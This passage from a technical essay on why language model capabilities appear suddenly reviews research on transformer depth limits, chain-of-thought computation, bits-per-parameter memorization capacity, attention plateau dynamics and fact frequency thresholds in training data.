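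Whether a network with enough layers learned the task also depended on the order of its training data. Networks trained directly on long sequences failed, so Merrill and Sabharwal started with sequences of length 2 and doubled the length in stages. They suspect that later positions add mostly noise to the gradient while a network still gets the early positions wrong.

Some tasks with many sequential steps need only logarithmic depth, which also weakens the conjecture of Wei and colleagues that a problem with *l* sequential steps might need on the order of *l* layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) studies a task in which the model finds the last earlier occurrence of the current token, moves to the token that followed it, and repeats this *k* times. The paper proves that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so a model can do 1,000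 repetitions with 11 layers. Trained networks appear to find similar shortcuts. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes work in which small transformers learned to find paths by keeping, for each vertex, a set of reachable vertices that grew exponentially with depth.

### Writing out intermediate steps

All these limits apply to a single pass through the network. A model that writes out intermediate steps before its answer (a chain of thought) gets another pass for every token it writes, and each pass can use what it has written so far. In the cup-swapping task, the model can write down the new arrangement after each swap. Each arrangement depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so computing it takes a fixed number of layers however long the list of swaps is.

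What a fixed-depth transformer can compute depends on how many intermediate steps it writes. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a survey by Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), reports that it can recognize every regular language with about as many steps as input tokens. With *T* steps, it can reproduce any circuit of *T* gates. But if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, Merrill and Sabharwal show that the model remains within TC⁰. There are then only polynomially many possible chains of thought, so a fixed-depth circuit could check them all at once and find the one the model would have written.

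*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) compares adding layers with writing intermediate tokens on questions made up of nested smaller questions, such as which US state's highest mountain has the lowest elevation. A transformer that answers directly can solve one level of nesting per layer, so it needs more layers for deeper questions. If it writes *n* tokens before answering a question of *n* parts, the number of layers can stay fixed. This is slower because the model must write the tokens one after another, whereas the deeper transformer solves all the questions at one level in parallel.

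Prompting or training a model to write out its steps can therefore give it a new capability without adding parameters. The model must still have learned to write correct and useful steps, which depends on its data and training. The minimum depth a network needs depends on both the task and the answer format. Small models that fail a test when they must answer immediately may pass when they can write out their steps first.

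### How many bits a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the storage limit with invented biographies. They generated people with random names, birth dates, universities, employers and other attributes, wrote these facts as English sentences, and trained models with the GPT-2 architecture only on those sentences. Because the facts were random, they knew exactly how many bits of information described each person. They used each model's loss on the names and attributes to calculate how many of those bits it must have stored.

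When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models at each size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held from 1 million to 500 million parameters and for many combinations of depth and width. With 100 exposures, the maximum fell to about 1 bit per parameter. With further training, the models could answer questions about the people, so they had not merely memorized the sentences.

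The number of exposures also affected the comparison between designs. Removing the feed-forward networks from every layer made almost no difference to storage with 1,000 exposures, but reduced it by a factor of more than 1.5 with 100. A design that is only slower to learn can therefore appear to have less capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that adding low-value text to the training data greatly reduced storage of the useful facts. A later section covers this competition for capacity.

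Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences of tokens instead of facts. These sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. As the training set grew, the total a model memorized rose and then leveled off, at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights. With 32-bit weights, the average rose to only 3.83. In the run they examined most closely, models trained on the two largest sets memorized less in total than those trained on smaller sets, reaching about 80 and 55 percent of the plateau. At the reported batch size and number of steps, these models saw each sequence only about 500 and 250 times, respectively. Morris and colleagues expected the totals to rise with longer training, and they describe all their estimates as lower bounds.

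In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters. They measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. Their paper is mainly about adapters, small sets of new weights that developers train on top of a frozen model. The adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per parameter.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could recall a set of random facts perfectly, with up to 40,000 exposures per fact. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, but the total number of parameters grew faster because they gave every person or object its own token. The table that holds one vector per token grew with the number of facts, and for the largest set it made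 up 99 percent of all parameters. With the table counted, storage came to between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for all but the smaller sets, so the slow growth in width does not contradict a fixed number of bits per parameter.

| Study | What the models memorized | Amount of training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 100 exposures | about 1 |
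| | | 1,000 exposures | about 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 1 million steps | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences | 16,000 steps | 3.0 |
| | | 256,000 steps | 3.95 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, recalled perfectly | up to 40,000 exposures | 2.0 to 2.2 |

The estimates agree to within a factor of two, even though the studies define and count what a model has stored in very different ways. All of the estimates come from models with at most about 500 million parameters, trained almost entirely on the material to be memorized.

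### From facts to bits to parameters

The model size needed to memorize the biographies of a million people depends partly on how much information they contain. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, an attribute with *m* equally likely values carries log₂ *m* bits.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
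| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

The city where a person works adds no information, because it follows from the employer. The model also has to store which names are in use. With a million names out of 160 million possible, this adds log₂ 160, or about 7.3 bits per person. The total is 54.9 bits per person, or about 55 million bits for the whole set.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that models recalled nearly everything as long as the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, about 31 million parameters would be enough to store 55 million bits of facts about people, if each person appeared 1,000 times in training. If each person appeared only 100 times, the model would store about 1 bit per parameter and would need at least 55 million parameters. Ten times as many exposures would therefore let a 40-million-parameter model store the data without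 being made larger, though someone who tested it after only 100 exposures might conclude that it was too small.

A smaller model with 15 million parameters could store about 30 million bits after 1,000 exposures, more than half of the total. Test scores could still jump as model size increases if each question required many facts at once.

### When does a minimum size explain a jump?

Every capability must have a minimum network size, since a network with no parameters can do nothing, but that minimum may be far below the size at which performance jumps.

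Three-digit addition can help test whether a model fails for lack of storage. There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers, and each answer takes at most 11 bits, so the complete table of answers takes fewer than 9 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, about 4.5 million parameters could hold it. The 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got only 1 percent of such sums right, although the table would have taken up less than 0.1 percent of its storage and the general rule for addition even less. The model had much else to store, but if that is why it failed, the explanation is how its capacity was allocated rather than its total capacity. The 2-bit figure also assumes that the model sees every sum 1,000 times in training, and web text probably contains most of them far fewer times.

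The expressive limit doesn't explain the failure either. A fixed-depth circuit can compute all the carries in parallel, so addition lies within TC⁰, and Yuan and colleagues are mistaken in listing multi-digit addition among the tasks that a fixed-depth transformer cannot compute. Researchers have measured a minimum size for learning addition by training many networks from different seeds, as a later section describes.

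*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of small transformers and large language models. Tasks predicted to be hard usually were, but many tasks predicted to be easy also proved hard to learn. Even a correct prediction of failure can have the wrong explanation. Several theories predict that transformers will struggle with parity, the task of deciding whether a whole string contains an odd number of 1s, because it is hard for them to represent. The trained transformers did fail, but they could not fit even their training examples, which Altabaa and colleagues attribute to an optimization barrier.

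Measured minimums have the same weakness, because experimenters find them by training. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had done, the minimum width grew roughly as the number of facts to the power 0.75, so ten times as many facts would need a network more than five times as wide. When they searched the training settings more fully, going from 5,000 facts to 50,000 raised the minimum width by less than 50 percent. Tan and colleagues found that an adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The cause was an output layer scaled so low that no token could get a probability above about 2 percent, rather than a lack of useful features in the network. Adding one trainable number to rescale the output raised storage to 3.23 bits per parameter.

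To show that a capacity limit explains a jump, an experimenter would first have to show that the task requires a network of about the size at which the jump occurs. Smaller models would also have to keep failing despite careful tuning, ample exposure to the data and several random seeds. Finally, the threshold should move as the theory predicts. If depth is the limit, doubling the length of the problem should raise the threshold by a fixed number of layers, and letting the model write out its steps should remove the threshold. If storage is the limit, doubling the number of facts should roughly double the parameters required. The state-tracking experiments come closest to meeting these conditions, because the length of problem a model could solve depended on depth as predicted and only weakly on width. No comparable evidence exists for the jumps in GPT-3 or LaMDA.

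*Olmo Hybrid* shows how hard it is to isolate an expressive limit in a full-scale language model. It replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter transformer with recurrent layers that can track state. The hybrid matched the original's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with 49 percent fewer training tokens. Greater expressive power may have reduced the amount of data required, but the link to state tracking is uncertain. After the main stage of training, the hybrid scored slightly lower than the original on code, where a benefit from state tracking would be expected.

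Storage probably limits how many rare facts large models know. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity. Across 93 models with published weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of model size accounted for 91 percent of the variation in accuracy. Models of a given size showed no clear improvement over time. On general benchmarks, however, models of a given size do improve quickly, and Li cites an estimate that the number of parameters needed for a given score halves about every three and a half months. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) attributes this trend to better data, algorithms and architectures. If a skill needs fewer parameters each year, the size at which it first appeared was not the minimum for the task.

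Li's evidence has two weaknesses. Larger models often train on more text, so they may have been exposed to each rare fact more often. Li also dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which makes accuracy look more dependent on size than it is. The lack of improvement over time is harder to dismiss, since training sets have grown and methods have improved. Even so, overall accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size, without a sudden jump.

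## The mathematics of a plateau followed by sudden improvement

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer attention model, reduced to two equations, to show how training dynamics alone can hold back a network with ample capacity and data. Attention is sparse when it concentrates on a few tokens. Similar plateaus appear when language models learn facts and in the Pythia runs described earlier.

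### A task with one relevant token

Each input is a sequence of *T* tokens, and each token is a list of *d* random numbers. The correct output depends only on the last token, x_T. It is y* = W*x_T, where W* is a fixed d × d matrix that the model has to discover. The model computes

y = W · (α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α_T x_T)

The attention weights α are positive and add up to 1. The model has one adjustable score per position, and a higher score gives that position more attention. During training, the model has to learn which position matters and how to turn the token there into the answer.

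The model has enough capacity for the task, because its error can be made arbitrarily small if W equals W* and the last position has a high enough score. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder version, in which the relevant position changes from one sequence to the next. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) showed that this kind of attention can reach the lowest possible error even in that version. A shortage of data can't cause a plateau either, because the analysis follows the gradient of the expected loss, as if every step averaged over unlimited fresh examples. Any plateau must therefore come from gradient descent itself.

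### Why neither part can learn first

At the start, all scores are equal, so each token gets a share 1/T of the attention, and W is zero. Two numbers then describe the whole course of training. One is *w*, which measures how far W has moved toward W*. It starts at 0 and equals √d when W matches W*. The other is Δ, the amount by which the relevant token's score exceeds the others. It determines the attention that the relevant token receives, α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^−Δ). They change over time as follows:

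dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w / (d(T − 1))

dΔ/dt = α(1 − α) · [ w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w² / (d(T − 1)) ]

In each equation, the term containing √d is the signal from the relevant token, and the other term comes from the noise of the irrelevant ones.

Every term in the equation for Δ contains *w*. While W is zero, the output is zero wherever the model attends, so the gradient contains no information about which token matters. Attention can't improve until W has partly aligned with W*. But the signal for *w* is proportional to α, which starts at 1/T. With d = 64 and T = 512, *w* initially grows by 1/4,096 per unit of time toward a target of 8. It would grow 512 times faster if all the attention were already on the right token.

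So *w* increases slowly, which gives attention a weak signal, and the extra attention then strengthens the signal for *w*. Each speeds up the other's growth, as the paired weights do in Nam and colleagues' model of parity tasks.

### How long the plateau lasts

Close to the starting point the equations simplify. Writing λ for 1/(√d·T),

dw/dt ≈ λ(1 + Δ) and dΔ/dt ≈ λw

The solution is w = sinh(λt) and Δ = cosh(λt) − 1, which both eventually grow like e^λt. The loss, as a fraction of its starting value, is then about 1 − λ·sinh(2λt). It has fallen by a fraction ε when sinh(2λt) = ε/λ. For large values, the inverse of sinh is close to a logarithm, which gives the escape time:

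t ≈ (√d · T / 2) · ln(ε · √d · T)

The plateau's length grows with the square root of the dimension *d* but is more sensitive to sequence length. Doubling the sequence length slightly more than doubles the plateau, while *d* has to quadruple to have roughly the same effect.

For d = 64 and T = 512, √d·T is 4,096. With ε = 0.8, the escape time is 2,048 × ln(3,277), or about 16,600 units. (Strictly, the logarithm should contain another factor of 2, which Zucchet and colleagues include in their appendix and which adds about 1,400 units.)

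That is roughly three times too long. In simulations, the time for the loss to fall by 80 percent closely followed 1.51 · T^0.99 · d^0.49, which gives about 5,600 units here. The trouble is that the formula extends an approximation for the very start of training to a point where most of the loss has gone. Attention actually rises exponentially with Δ, as about e^Δ/T. Keeping the exponential multiplies the early growth rates by e^Δ:

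dw/dt ≈ λe^Δ and dΔ/dt ≈ λwe^Δ

Dividing one by the other gives w² = 2Δ, and integrating gives a plateau length of √(π/2)·√d·T, or about 1.25·√d·T. That is 5,100 units, close to the length in the simulations. The formula also has no logarithm, which fits the measured exponents of almost exactly 1 and ½.

The same approximation shows how little is visible during the plateau:

| Time | Attention on the relevant token | Fall in loss |
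|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 2,700 | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| 4,300 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 4,900 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 5,100 | 10% | 7% |

Someone who stopped training after 4,300 units would see a model that had learned nothing, although more than three quarters of the plateau had passed.

### Two kinds of repetition

Suppose the relevant token appears *B* times in each sequence instead of once. It then receives *B* times as much attention at the start of training, and T/B replaces *T* in the escape time. For *B* = 4, the formula gives 512 × ln(819), or about 3,400 units instead of 16,600. The fit to simulations gives about 1,400 instead of 5,600.

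To create repetition across examples, Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant token with probability *p*, using the same replacement token throughout training. Lampinen, D'Angelo and colleagues, in a talk also titled *The emergence of sparse attention*, illustrate the two kinds of repetition with the Harry Potter books. Harry's name appears many times within a chapter, which is repetition in context, and it appears more often than Sirius Black's across the books, which is repetition across examples.

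A token that keeps coming back lets the model learn the corresponding part of W early. That part is enough to show attention which position matters, and the added attention speeds up learning of the rest of W. The length of the plateau is proportional to

√d · T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64, the plateau is shorter by a factor of 1.2 at p = 0.1, 1.8 at p = 0.2 and 3.3 at p = 0.4. The plateau is also shorter on test data without the repeated token. At p = 1, its length no longer depends on the dimension d, because the model has only one input to learn.

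The advantage of repetition is temporary. Each repeated example replaces one that would have taught the model about other tokens, so the remaining parts of W improve more slowly after the plateau. Unlike transformers, the simplified model does not overfit, because the correct answer for the repeated token is still the one given by W*.

Charton and Kempe (2024) had earlier found a similar benefit in arithmetic. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, they trained transformers on problems such as finding greatest common divisors. For the same number of training steps, models that repeatedly saw a small set of examples did better than models that saw a larger set once.

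It isn't clear that the mechanism above is responsible. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compute the parity of six bits out of 20. Networks trained on 16,384 examples learned the task in 1,500 steps, while those trained on all 1,048,576 possible inputs took more than 2,000. Training first on a small set with random labels, then on the large set with true labels, gave a comparable speedup. Random labels contain no information about the six bits, so extra exposure to the pattern can't explain that speedup. The researchers propose that chance correlations in a small sample make the output layer grow sooner, which enlarges the updates to the input layer. Better starting scales or separate learning rates for the layers could close the gap. Some of the reported benefit of repetition may therefore come from compensating for badly scaled weights.

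They don't expect the effect to be visible in most web text, where repetition measurably raises loss. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted 10 percent of the training tokens to repeated documents and varied how often each one recurred. In the worst case, with somewhat more than 100 repeats, a 344-million-parameter model only matched the loss it could have reached without repetition using 67 percent of the compute. Repeating a tiny set very many times usually did less harm. They measured average loss on held-out text, so repetition could still help a particular skill appear sooner.

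### Does this hold in transformers?

Zucchet and colleagues repeated the task with two-layer transformers trained with Adam. They put the relevant token at a random position in each sequence and marked it with an extra input feature. The loss again stayed flat and then dropped sharply, after about

0.76 · d^1.29 · T^0.80 · B^−0.80 steps

Context length mattered somewhat less than in the simplified model, and dimension mattered much more. Repeating a token across examples still shortened the plateau, especially at high dimension, but no power law fit this effect.

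The exponents also depended on details of the setup. In one-layer transformers, the exponent for *T* was 0.58 when the relevant position varied and 0.29 when it stayed the same. Plain stochastic gradient descent raised the exponent to 1.07, and on the hardest versions of the task the plateau was almost 100 times longer than with Adam. This makes sense if tiny gradients cause the plateau, since Adam compensates for them.

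I trust the direction of that comparison more than its size, because Zucchet and colleagues tuned the learning rates by hand. Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, cite work in which carefully tuned gradient descent with small batches performs about as well as Adam on language models. Their own results show that an optimizer gap doesn't require attention. When they simplified a one-layer transformer until it learned only how common each token is, plain gradient descent was still slower than sign descent on rare tokens, as in the simulations behind the Domino model. They proved that plain gradient descent with a fixed step size needs a number of steps that grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size, while for sign descent the number grows at most roughly with the square of the logarithm of vocabulary size.

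Baherwani and colleagues tested more directly whether attention is the bottleneck. They trained four-layer transformers on rows of colored cells, where each cell's next color depends on three neighboring cells in the previous row. The network must also infer from earlier rows which of 256 rules applies. Longer rows lengthened the plateau multiplicatively, and with 512 cells no network made progress in 10,000 steps. When they biased attention toward the three relevant cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every row length. The number of rules and colors did not affect the plateau's length.

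The equations for the single-token task give a similar result. If all attention is on the relevant token from the start, the loss falls by 80 percent after (d/2)·ln 5 units of time, or about 50 for d = 64, regardless of sequence length. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) also identifies slow learning of attention as a key bottleneck in other algorithmic tasks.

But sparser patterns are sometimes easier to learn. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of chosen input bits. With 16 input bits, the hardest parities were those of about half the bits. With 32, the networks learned almost no parities within 10,000 steps except those of a single bit or all 32. The explanation based on one relevant token leaves out the difficulty of combining several tokens.

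Whether larger networks escape the plateau sooner is also unsettled. Zucchet and colleagues found that going from one attention head to four lengthened the plateau by about 25 percent, though they did not retune the learning rate. Baherwani and colleagues found that adding heads of a given size consistently lowered the final loss. They suggest that each head has a separate chance of finding the right pattern, so more heads make success more likely.

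### Recalling a pair from the context

In the associative recall task, the model receives a list of paired tokens followed by one token from the list, and has to produce its partner. If the list contains "K R" and "M B" and ends with "M", the answer is "B". Transformers usually solve this with two sparse attention patterns in different layers. One links each token to the token before it, and the other finds the earlier match and copies its partner.

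Zucchet and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on this task and recorded when accuracy passed 5 percent. The time followed

0.55 · (vocabulary size)^0.79 · (number of pairs)^2.25 steps

With a vocabulary of 256 tokens, this comes to about 22,500 steps for 16 pairs and 107,000 for 32. They suspect the exponent for pairs is so high because the network has to learn both attention patterns together, and it learns each slowly while the other is missing. Accuracy did rise in a single jump, as the two patterns formed at the same time.

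Repetition in training also helped here, as measured on test data without repetition. Repeating the relevant pair in the context made the ability appear up to four times sooner, and asking about two particular tokens more often made it appear up to twice as soon. But too much repetition led to strategies that failed on the test. For instance, when the relevant pair appears several times, a model can answer with the most frequent value and never learn to look up the match. In some of these runs, test accuracy began to rise only late in training.

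### The number of exposures is not a constant

The exposure explanation concerns how many sequences the model sees before the plateau ends. In one check of the equations, Zucchet and colleagues used batches of 32 sequences and a learning rate of 1, so one unit of time was one step. At those settings, the model sees about 180,000 sequences during a plateau of 5,600 units. Halving the sequence length would halve that number. Doubling the batch size would roughly double it, because the plateau would still last about as many steps.

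When each sequence contains four copies of the relevant token, the model needs only about 45,000 sequences. These contain about 180,000 copies in total, so in this case one could still treat the threshold as fixed by counting appearances of the token instead of examples. Counting appearances does not remove the effect of context length, because a longer sequence contains no more copies of the relevant token.

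The fitted power laws show how the required number of exposures changes at a fixed batch size:

| Change | Simplified model | Two-layer transformer | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context twice as long | × 2.0 | × 1.7 | × 4.8 |
| Dimension or vocabulary twice as large | × 1.4 | × 2.4 | × 1.7 |
| Relevant token twice in the context | ÷ 2.0 | ÷ 1.7 | no fitted value |

The length of the plateau also depends on the form of the relationship the model has to learn. Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks*, analyzed one-layer attention trained on each example only once, so the number of steps equals the number of exposures. Most of the steps go into escaping the uninformative starting point. For the simplest relationships, the number of steps needed to escape grows in proportion to the dimension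 *d*. For some relationships that give a weaker initial signal, it grows as *d*³, so doubling the dimension requires eight times as many exposures.

When Zucchet and colleagues trained the simplified model from five seeds, all the runs stayed close to the curve from the equations. An experimenter who measured the threshold number of exposures at a single context length, with one optimizer and one batch size, would therefore get nearly the same number each time and could easily mistake it for a property of the task.

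## Counting how often released models saw a fact

Some developers publish a language model's training data along with the model, and a few also publish checkpoints saved during training. Researchers can then count how often a fact appeared before a given checkpoint and test whether the model knew it at that point. These comparisons are the main evidence for exposure thresholds outside purpose-built experiments.

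*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) reported that accuracy on factual questions correlates strongly with the number of training documents that mention the relevant person, place or thing. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy in Pythia-12B also correlates, though less strongly, with the frequency of the particular name used in the question. These correlations alone don't establish a threshold, which would require accuracy to stay low up to some count and then rise sharply.

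### How to count a fact

A fact in these studies has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Miles Davis", "plays" and "trumpet". Text can state a fact in too many ways to search for them all, so researchers count the passages in which the subject and object both appear. They use these co-occurrences as a proxy for exposures.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed count in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training batches anyone can reconstruct in order. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and recorded each time two of them appeared in the same training sequence. Counting by document gives slightly higher numbers because developers split long documents into several sequences, which can separate two names.

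Studies differ in what they count as an occurrence, so the same count can mean different things. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) counted names, including known aliases, only when they appeared in the same sentence. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) used context to label every mention of an entity in English Wikipedia, so "the team" can count as a mention of the Buffalo Bills, and "Buffalo" as a mention of either the team or the city. In samples of the passages retrieved this way, more than 97 percent mentioned the intended entity, compared with as few as 27 percent for a plain text search that included aliases.

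### Thresholds of 1,000 to 4,000 co-occurrences

Merullo and colleagues did not look for the point at which a model learns a single fact. They asked when it develops a simple internal rule for a whole relation, such as the one from countries to their capitals. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector, at every layer. Let *s* be the subject's vector at a middle layer and *o* the final vector from which the model predicts the object. The relation has a linear representation if one matrix W and one vector *b* give

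o ≈ Ws + b

for nearly every subject. To estimate W, they took eight examples of the relation, computed how small changes in *s* would change *o*, and averaged the results.

They then used W in reverse to calculate how to alter the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The causality score is the share of such edits that work. Faithfulness is how often the linear rule matches the model's answer. They preferred the causality score because an early checkpoint that answers every question with the same word can score well on faithfulness.

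They started with 25 relations and dropped one for which 74 percent of the answers were Antarctica. For the OLMo models they used eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. Causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences per subject-object pair, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency alone and 0.59 for the object's. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once a relation's pairs had co-occurred often enough:

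| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

In the OLMo models, relations above the threshold had high scores even at very early checkpoints. Comparing checkpoints can help tell exposure apart from capacity allocation. In a finished model, a fact's count is proportional to its share of the data, but the same count is a larger share at an earlier checkpoint. An average of 1,000 co-occurrences within 41 billion tokens is one per 41 million tokens, while 1,000 within 2 trillion is one per 2 billion. If both relations become linear at about the same count, although their shares differ by a factor of almost 50, that would favor a pure exposure threshold.

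The evidence for this is fairly loose, however. Merullo and colleagues give one threshold per model, not one per checkpoint, and we can't infer the threshold for a rare relation late in training from a common relation that is far above 1,000 exposures early on. Some relations also became linear below the threshold, so reaching it is usually enough but not always necessary.

The threshold appears to fall as models grow, which it must do if exposure is to explain jumps in capability between models trained on the same data. But three models are too few to establish this trend, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge. Judging from the two OLMo models, a 6-billion-parameter model should need about 1,100 co-occurrences, but GPT-J, which is that size, needed nearly twice as many. GPT-J was trained on a different corpus, and Merullo and colleagues counted its co-occurrences by document, although the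 counting method alone makes only a small difference.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) later found a weaker relationship across 28 relations in the newer OLMo 3 7B. Co-occurrence correlated with faithfulness at 0.46, and the frequency of the object alone correlated at 0.57. The study used faithfulness instead of causality, a different kind of correlation and a somewhat different set of relations, so it is not a failed replication, but it does suggest that the figure of 0.82 depends on how one measures linearity.

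The thresholds also describe averages over a relation, and individual facts are much less predictable. Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate how often names appeared in the training data from how well the linear rule worked. Their estimates of the object's frequency were within a factor of ten about 70 percent of the time, but for subject-object pairs they barely beat a guess based on the average. In one test on GPT-J, "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times in the training data, but they estimated 5,826 from the fact about Prince William's mother and 131 from the same fact about Prince Harry.

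A model can answer correctly without a linear representation. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 percent of stars when given five examples, although its causality score was only 44 percent and each star had co-occurred with its constellation about 21 times on average. Some of these answers may not be recall, because a star's name can include the standard abbreviation for its constellation, as "rho01 Cnc" does for Cancer.

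### Do individual facts have a threshold?

Christoph and colleagues argue against looking for a single moment at which a model learns a fact. A model may answer correctly at one checkpoint and wrongly at the next, or guess the answer from related facts. They trained eight models of 172 million to 432 million parameters on Wikipedia, tested them with multiple-choice questions, and fitted a smooth curve for the probability of a correct answer after *x* co-occurrences:

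F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

A larger α means that the model learns more from each exposure. For their two models with the Llama architecture, α was 0.103 and 0.120, which gives these predictions:

| Co-occurrences | 208 million parameters | 360 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 31% | 34% |
| 100 | 45% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 71% |

The fitted curves have no threshold because the formula cannot produce one. The formula also fits common facts badly. On facts with at least 1,024 co-occurrences, the two models scored 89 and 85 percent, but the larger model's curve doesn't reach 85 percent until more than 2 million co-occurrences. The real increase must be steeper than the fitted one at some point.

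A smooth average could also come from many separate jumps, as in the quantization model. The results of Christoph and colleagues are therefore evidence against a single threshold shared by all facts, but not against each fact having its own threshold.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a gradual increase in much larger models. They asked 16 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored the results for accuracy and relevance. Because the training data were mostly secret, they used the number of published works on each topic as a proxy for its frequency. The score followed an S-shaped curve:

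quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. P and S together explained 60 percent of the variation. Larger models also correctly recalled works that were more obscure. The median correct reference had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

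The formula can't be used to estimate how many fewer exposures a larger model needs. Taken literally, it implies that increasing parameters tenfold has the same effect as increasing the number of published works more than a thousandfold. In Merullo and colleagues' data, a sevenfold increase in parameters reduced the threshold only fourfold. This gap probably arises because a topic with more publications mostly has more different works to recall, not more mentions of each one.

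An S-shaped curve may explain two seemingly conflicting findings about which facts benefit from a larger model. Christoph and colleagues found that size helped with rarer facts but made no consistent difference above 1,024 co-occurrences. Gottesman and colleagues, who trained models of 170 million to 1 billion parameters, found that size helped with facts that co-occurred in at least 100 passages and made little difference to rarer ones. Their models had to produce the answer, which is harder than choosing it from a list. On such a test, rare facts may lie on the flat lower part of the curve for every model size, whereas common facts on a multiple-choice test are close to the top. Size would matter most on the steep part of the curve between them.

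### Frequent facts forgotten and rare ones learned

Gottesman and colleagues tested their 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and compared changes in its answers with the number of times each fact had appeared since the previous test. The model was more likely to learn frequent facts overall, but it also forgot 5.2 percent of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned 8 percent of those that had appeared 1 to 10 times. This suggests that no fixed number of exposures ensures that a fact stays learned.

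Some of this is probably noise from right-or-wrong scoring. In a related test, the facts whose answers changed most often during training were also the easiest to override with a false statement in the prompt, which suggests that the model had learned them only weakly. Even so, if there were a clean threshold, facts with more than 1,000 recent exposures would not be so close to the borderline.

Timing also mattered. The model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. It learned facts about countries best in steps 80,000 to 100,000 and facts about religion best in steps 60,000 to 80,000. This is hard to explain if only the number of times the model saw a fact matters.

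*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B on the same 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The probability of a correct answer correlated at 0.93 with the logarithm of a fact's frequency. The frequency cutoff that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it did not ranged from 12 co-occurrences in Spanish to 108 in English and 3,485 in Arabic.

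I would not read these cutoffs as exposure thresholds. When a model fails on most facts in a language, the best cutoff tends to be high because predicting failure for nearly every fact is usually right. The cutoffs' errors are more informative. In Arabic, the model recalled 209 facts that fell below the cutoff. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, so a model can know a fact in one language because it saw the fact in another.

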